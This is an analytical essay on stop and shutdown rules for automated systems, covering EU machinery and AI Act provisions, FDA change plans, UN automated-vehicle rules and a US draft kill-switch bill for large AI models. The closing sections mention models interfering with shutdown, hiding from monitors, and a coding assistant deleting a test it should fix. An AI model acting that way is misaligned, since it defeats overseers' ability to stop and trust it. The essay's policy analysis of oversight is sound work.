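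Under an annex, the section on stopping, which contains the emergency stop rules, "does not apply to the travelling function" of vehicles. Those rules therefore cover a vehicle's lifting forks, while separate braking rules cover its driving. The braking rules require a main device for slowing and stopping. Where needed for safety, they also require an emergency device with fully independent controls, in case the main device fails or loses power.

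The clause on remote supervisors lets a supervisor stop, start or move an autonomous machine only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when a camera had failed, which can hardly be the intention. Another sentence reduces the problem by forbidding the machine to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. A sensible maker would let the stop command through in every case and apply the conditions only to starting and moving.

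As evidence, the regulation requires a risk assessment covering the machine's foreseeable lifetime, including any intended evolution of its behaviour. The maker then signs a declaration that the machine conforms and keeps that declaration up to date. If the maker follows a European standard that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements that the standard covers.

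Some provisions would help with checks after an update. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the maker must supply any special equipment and test procedures they need. The warehouse supervisor can therefore repeat the maker's stop test, but the provision does not specify when. The five-year log of safety software records which version was installed on a given day, but not whether the vehicle could stop.

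An older EU law on work equipment, Directive 2009/104/EC, comes closer to requiring a new check. Under it, employers must have equipment inspected after events that may have made it unsafe, such as "modification work", but only if the equipment's conditions of use can cause dangerous deterioration. Its drafters were probably thinking of physical modifications, and it is unclear whether a downloaded software update counts.

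### When is a modification substantial?

The strongest trigger in the machinery regulation is a "substantial modification". Whoever carries one out professionally takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer for the affected machine and has to assess its conformity again. A modification is substantial only if

- someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in service,
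- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it,
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and
- it then requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition excludes more than one might expect.

| Change to the warehouse vehicle | Planned by the maker? | Protection it requires | Substantial? |
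|---|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the network monthly, as its manual describes | Yes | None | No |
| A contractor raises the top speed to 2.5 metres per second | No | A longer-range scanner and a reprogrammed monitor | Yes |
| A contractor fits a taller mast | No | Ballast to stop the vehicle tipping over | Yes |
| The warehouse manager shrinks the detection zone | No | Only the old setting | Probably not |

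The shrunken zone could kill someone, but restoring a setting does not add a guard or device. The regulation covers the shrunken zone under its separate ban on dangerous changes to settings.

A change that the maker planned is not a substantial modification, but the definition does not say when the planning has to take place. Suppose the maker itself raises the speed to 2.5 metres per second, which nobody had considered when it sold the vehicle. If planning the update before sending it is enough, no update from the maker can ever be a substantial modification, however much it lengthens the stopping distance. Counting only what the maker had planned when it first assessed the machine seems to fit the purpose better, because the original risk assessment can cover only changes that somebody had in mind. Even on the more lenient reading, the maker has to correct machines that turn out to be unsafe,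 but that duty takes effect after a problem appears, whereas a new assessment might find the problem first.

### What does "self-evolving" mean?

For most machines, the maker assesses conformity itself. The European Union requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, for a short list of products. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system. The requirement gives makers a useful incentive to keep machine learning out of the stop and the person detector, because they then avoid the outside assessment.

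The regulation defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving", and readers disagree about what it covers. On the narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep changing by themselves after the sale, such as a person detector that retrains itself each night. A detector whose parameters stay fixed between the maker's updates would not count. On the broad reading, it covers any safety function produced by machine learning, including the fixed detector.

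The wording favours the narrow reading. If all machine learning counted, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing. The rules on risk assessment also refer to the behaviour's "intended evolution" over the machine's life, which suggests change after delivery.

The best argument for the broad reading is the list's purpose. A product can be listed because the methods for assessing the risks of new technology are uncertain, and a person detector that stays fixed is as hard to specify as one that changes overnight. A detector that its maker retrains every month may also change as much over a year as one that retrains itself.

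On the narrow reading, the warehouse vehicle's maker can build in a camera detector, retrain it monthly and assess it in-house. If another company sold the same detector as a separate safety component, the detector would fall under "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". That company could assess it in-house only by following listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A standard written for laser scanners would be very unlikely to cover them all for a neural network.

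Where the law requires a notified body, the maker can choose whether the body examines a representative design, approves and audits the maker's quality system, or checks each machine individually. Under the EU's usual procedure for examining a design, the maker must report later changes that may affect conformity and get additional approval for them. This is probably the closest European machinery law comes to requiring a new check after an update. The quality-system procedure would be more practical for a maker that releases updates monthly, but the body would then assess how the maker tests its stops rather than test each new version.

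A detector that learns on the vehicle also has to satisfy the ban on dangerous changes during learning. The maker has a good argument that the detector complies if the separately wired monitor can keep every mistake the network can make from becoming dangerous. If the stop relies on the detector, the maker needs something like a region of parameter values certified as safe, including in rare cases.

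### The AI Act and changes planned in advance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is better than a duty only to switch the system off, because it also covers the state the system is left in. The article sets no time limit for stopping, so the provider still has to choose one and justify it in the technical documentation.

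High-risk systems include certain AI safety components in products that need outside assessment, and AI safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas and electricity. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own approval laws instead.

The Act is also more precise about updates than the machinery regulation. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it "in the initial conformity assessment" and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. Because the change must have been foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, a provider cannot avoid a new one by planning the change the week before release. The machinery regulation leaves this question of timing open. For a system that continues to learn, the provider can describe the changes in advance, and changes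 within that description do not count as substantial.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Under the original Act, a machine could fall under both the AI Act and the machinery regulation, and negotiators on the amendment debated whether machinery should follow the AI Act directly or only through its own regulation. Either way, the machinery regulation's stop requirements will apply to the warehouse vehicle before the AI Act's duties do.

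Since 2022, American medical device law has expressly let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a plan of this kind, called a "predetermined change control plan", together with a device. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission.

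Suppose an infusion pump uses a neural network to detect a blocked tube. Its plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals, provided that each new version detects at least 99% of the blockages in a fixed test set and still stops or keeps running correctly for each drug. The plan would not cover a version that failed either requirement, or one that made a change the plan did not mention, such as a different response to a blockage. A plan like this can require a new stop test for every update, but only if it includes that test.

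### Cars that stop in an unsafe place

The United Nations is preparing the first international rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vote did not complete the legal process, although news reports described it as adoption. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation 185 will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles before sale.

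The evidence for approval comes mainly from the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for controlling risk, must pass an audit and cover the vehicle's whole life. The manufacturer must also show that its test methods are credible, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and that it monitors vehicles in service. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies on this evidence more than on strict tests with pass marks. That suits vehicles that meet widely varying situations, but it gives an inspector less to measure. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, a British paper from September found that the regulation has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements.

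An automated car that cannot continue has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for the minimal risk condition. The regulation specifies when the car must do this but not how. Under draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Possible stopping places include the traffic lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot.

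Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach the condition when it was necessary. But *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering society SAE, points out that this requirement does not cover a car that stops successfully in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The requirement also does not cover conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop.

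In July, the working group changed the draft guidance so that a car also fails if it does not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes. The group removed the passages about where the car stops and postponed dealing with cases in which the stopping place contributes to a collision. The manufacturer therefore largely sets its own standard. If its safety case says that a car should stop in its lane after losing its connection, a hundred such stops on an elevated road would not count as failures. Other reporting duties might still apply, for instance after a serious crash.

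Regulators have reason to be cautious about defining a safe place. A shoulder that is safe by day may be dangerous in fog, and a fixed list of approved spots might make a damaged car cross two lanes of traffic to reach one. Requiring reports would avoid this problem because it would not restrict where the car stops. It would also give regulators figures that they now have to piece together from news stories and complaints.

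Several countries want more detail. Canada has proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that any automated car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules, which is stricter than ISO's approach of letting it break some. Britain has suggested considering what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive, which caused the long waits in San Francisco. The group that will take up these questions starts work on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

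### Does a new driving model need new approval?

Another UN rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to manage updates through an audited process, and the European Union has moved to make the regulation part of whole-vehicle approval. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which decides whether the approval needs extending and whether to require new tests.

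Identification numbers are used to track this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that the manufacturer assigns one for each regulation involved in an update, unless it plans no software updates for that system. The number for passenger-car brakes, for example, is the R13-HSWIN. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would add such numbers to the approval documents for braking, steering and automated driving, and would avoid repeating tests where possible.

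Regulation 156 also requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software version or go into a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement covers only the installation, so it would not have helped with Volvo's faulty brake software, which installed successfully.

The regulation's main weakness is that it relies on the manufacturer to recognise what an update affects. A manufacturer that expected a camera fix like Volvo's to affect only the camera would have no reason to ask for a new brake test. The process is still worth having, because it forces someone to consider what the update affects and leaves a record of their conclusion.

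Cars driven by a neural network raise the opposite problem. Retraining may affect almost everything the car does, so a strict authority might ask for an extended approval every time. To avoid this, the Netherlands presented a paper in October 2026 proposing an "AI management system", according to GlobalAutoRegs. This organisational layer would cover the manufacturer's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would assess it, removing the need to design AI tests for particular products or to approve model updates again.

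The proposal has no legal force, but the idea is reasonable. An authority that needs three months to approve a monthly update will always be assessing an obsolete version, and the delay could leave cars on the road with a known fault. Regulators already audit manufacturers' processes for cybersecurity and updates. But a well-run process can still produce a better driver and a less effective emergency brake, as in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues. An audit of the training process would not reveal this unless the process included testing the two together.

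A compromise would be to approve the process for ordinary driving behaviour but require new evidence about the stop whenever an update changes its speed limits, sensors or brakes, or a network it relies on. The UN has not settled the question. "System updates and thresholds" and end-to-end driving networks are both on the agenda for the group's next phase. Japan has raised concerns that the decisions of end-to-end networks are hard to interpret, reproduce and trace after an accident.

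The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if a defect appears. The regulator is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on improvements made after deployment, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

### Switching off a model in a data centre

Many copies of a large AI model run at once, on thousands of processors that are often spread across several data centres. To stop the model, the company running it can turn away new requests, end the running programs or cut the power. Each copy stops quickly once it receives the command, but the command has to reach every copy. If it reaches 99.9% of 10,000 copies, ten keep running.

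The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's bill H.R. 9917, would make the ability to stop a model a legal requirement for some AI companies in the United States. The July 2026 draft covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such models to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill's passage. Those rules would require each company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

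The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. The last column of the table below shows why several measures may be necessary.

| Measure | What it does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits the model's speed, users or computing power | The same behaviour, more slowly |
| Restricting a capability | For example, blocks the model from running code | Harm through its other capabilities |
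| Suspending an account | Cuts off one user | The same person with a new account |
| Stopping inference | Ends the model's computation | Programs that it has already started elsewhere |
| Falling back | Moves dependent services to a backup or an earlier version | Faults that the two versions share |

Falling back to an earlier version is the nearest equivalent to a safe state, since a shutdown mostly endangers those who depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort emergency calls needs something to take over within seconds. Under the draft, the department only has to consider this measure, so companies might not have to keep an earlier version ready or show that their customers' systems still work with it. An untested fallback can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

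The duty applies only to what the company controls. If a company has published a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the company can't stop. Under the draft, the department must take the availability of parameters into account when it updates the definitions of who and what the law covers. The list of required abilities doesn't mention stopping a training run, although "shut down" could be read to include it.

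### A switch that nobody has to test

The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. After an order, the company has to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review.

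This check is sensible, but it comes after the emergency. The draft does not require a company to test the switch beforehand, or to retest it after changing the model or the servers it runs on. The word "maintain" does make the duty continuous, so a company would be in breach if an update disabled the switch. The department could use its investigative powers to look for such faults. It must also publish standards for shutting models down. These might recommend drills, but companies would be free to ignore them.

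Another clause weakens the incentive to look for faults. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company moves its model to a new data centre in March, and the stop command no longer reaches a tenth of the servers. The company finds out in September, when it receives an order and the command fails on those servers. Read literally, the clause gives the company until October to fix the fault without penalty, even though the fault had existed for six months. Without a duty to test, a company that never looks for faults is better protected than one that finds the fault in April and takes two months to fix it.

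The bill's definition of an incident also excludes tests. If a model interferes with its shutdown in a structured test, the company doesn't have to report it under this bill, and the department can't issue an order because of it. There is a good reason for this, since companies would run fewer rigorous tests if each bad result could lead to a shutdown order. But the bill could require a report without giving the department any power to intervene.

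California came closer to requiring regular checks two years earlier. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including stopping training, and to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. An annual audit would still have missed most updates to models that change every few weeks.

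A company could run a useful drill without interrupting the whole service. After each release, it could send the stop command to 1% of its servers, measure the time until the last copy of the model stops, and check that the affected customers move to the backup. Over a year, it could rotate the drill through every data centre. The drill would reveal servers that the command fails to reach, but it would not show that a model could never interfere with the command.

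### Should a government hold the switch?

A company may hesitate to switch off its own product. It loses revenue every hour the product is off, its customers may sue, and its staff may hope to fix the fault while the service runs, as Knight's did. A government can also see incidents at several companies at once. An emergency order to stop a service is of little use if the service was built without a way to stop it, and building in a switch is much cheaper than losing control. European law already goes some way in this direction, since the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

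The objections concern who decides, and on what grounds. The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that could include a coding assistant that deletes a test it was told to repair. The draft requires orders to be proportionate, but a government hostile to a particular company might still use the definition against it.

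The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must comply in the meantime. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't respond, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Five days is a long time for a hospital or power company that depends on the model, and a mistaken order could do more harm than the incident that prompted it. The draft requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but not when it issues emergency orders.

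The switch also needs protection, because an attacker who took control of it could cut off every customer at once. The penalties may also be too small for the largest companies. The maximum for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from its model would lose more money by obeying than by paying the penalty. The Attorney General could still ask a court to force the company to comply.

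These objections apply much more to the power to give orders than to the duty to have a working switch. Congress could require companies to build the switch, test it after each release and report the results, while limiting emergency orders to narrower grounds and involving the courts sooner. The present draft instead allows orders on broad grounds and does not require anyone to check in advance whether the company could carry them out.
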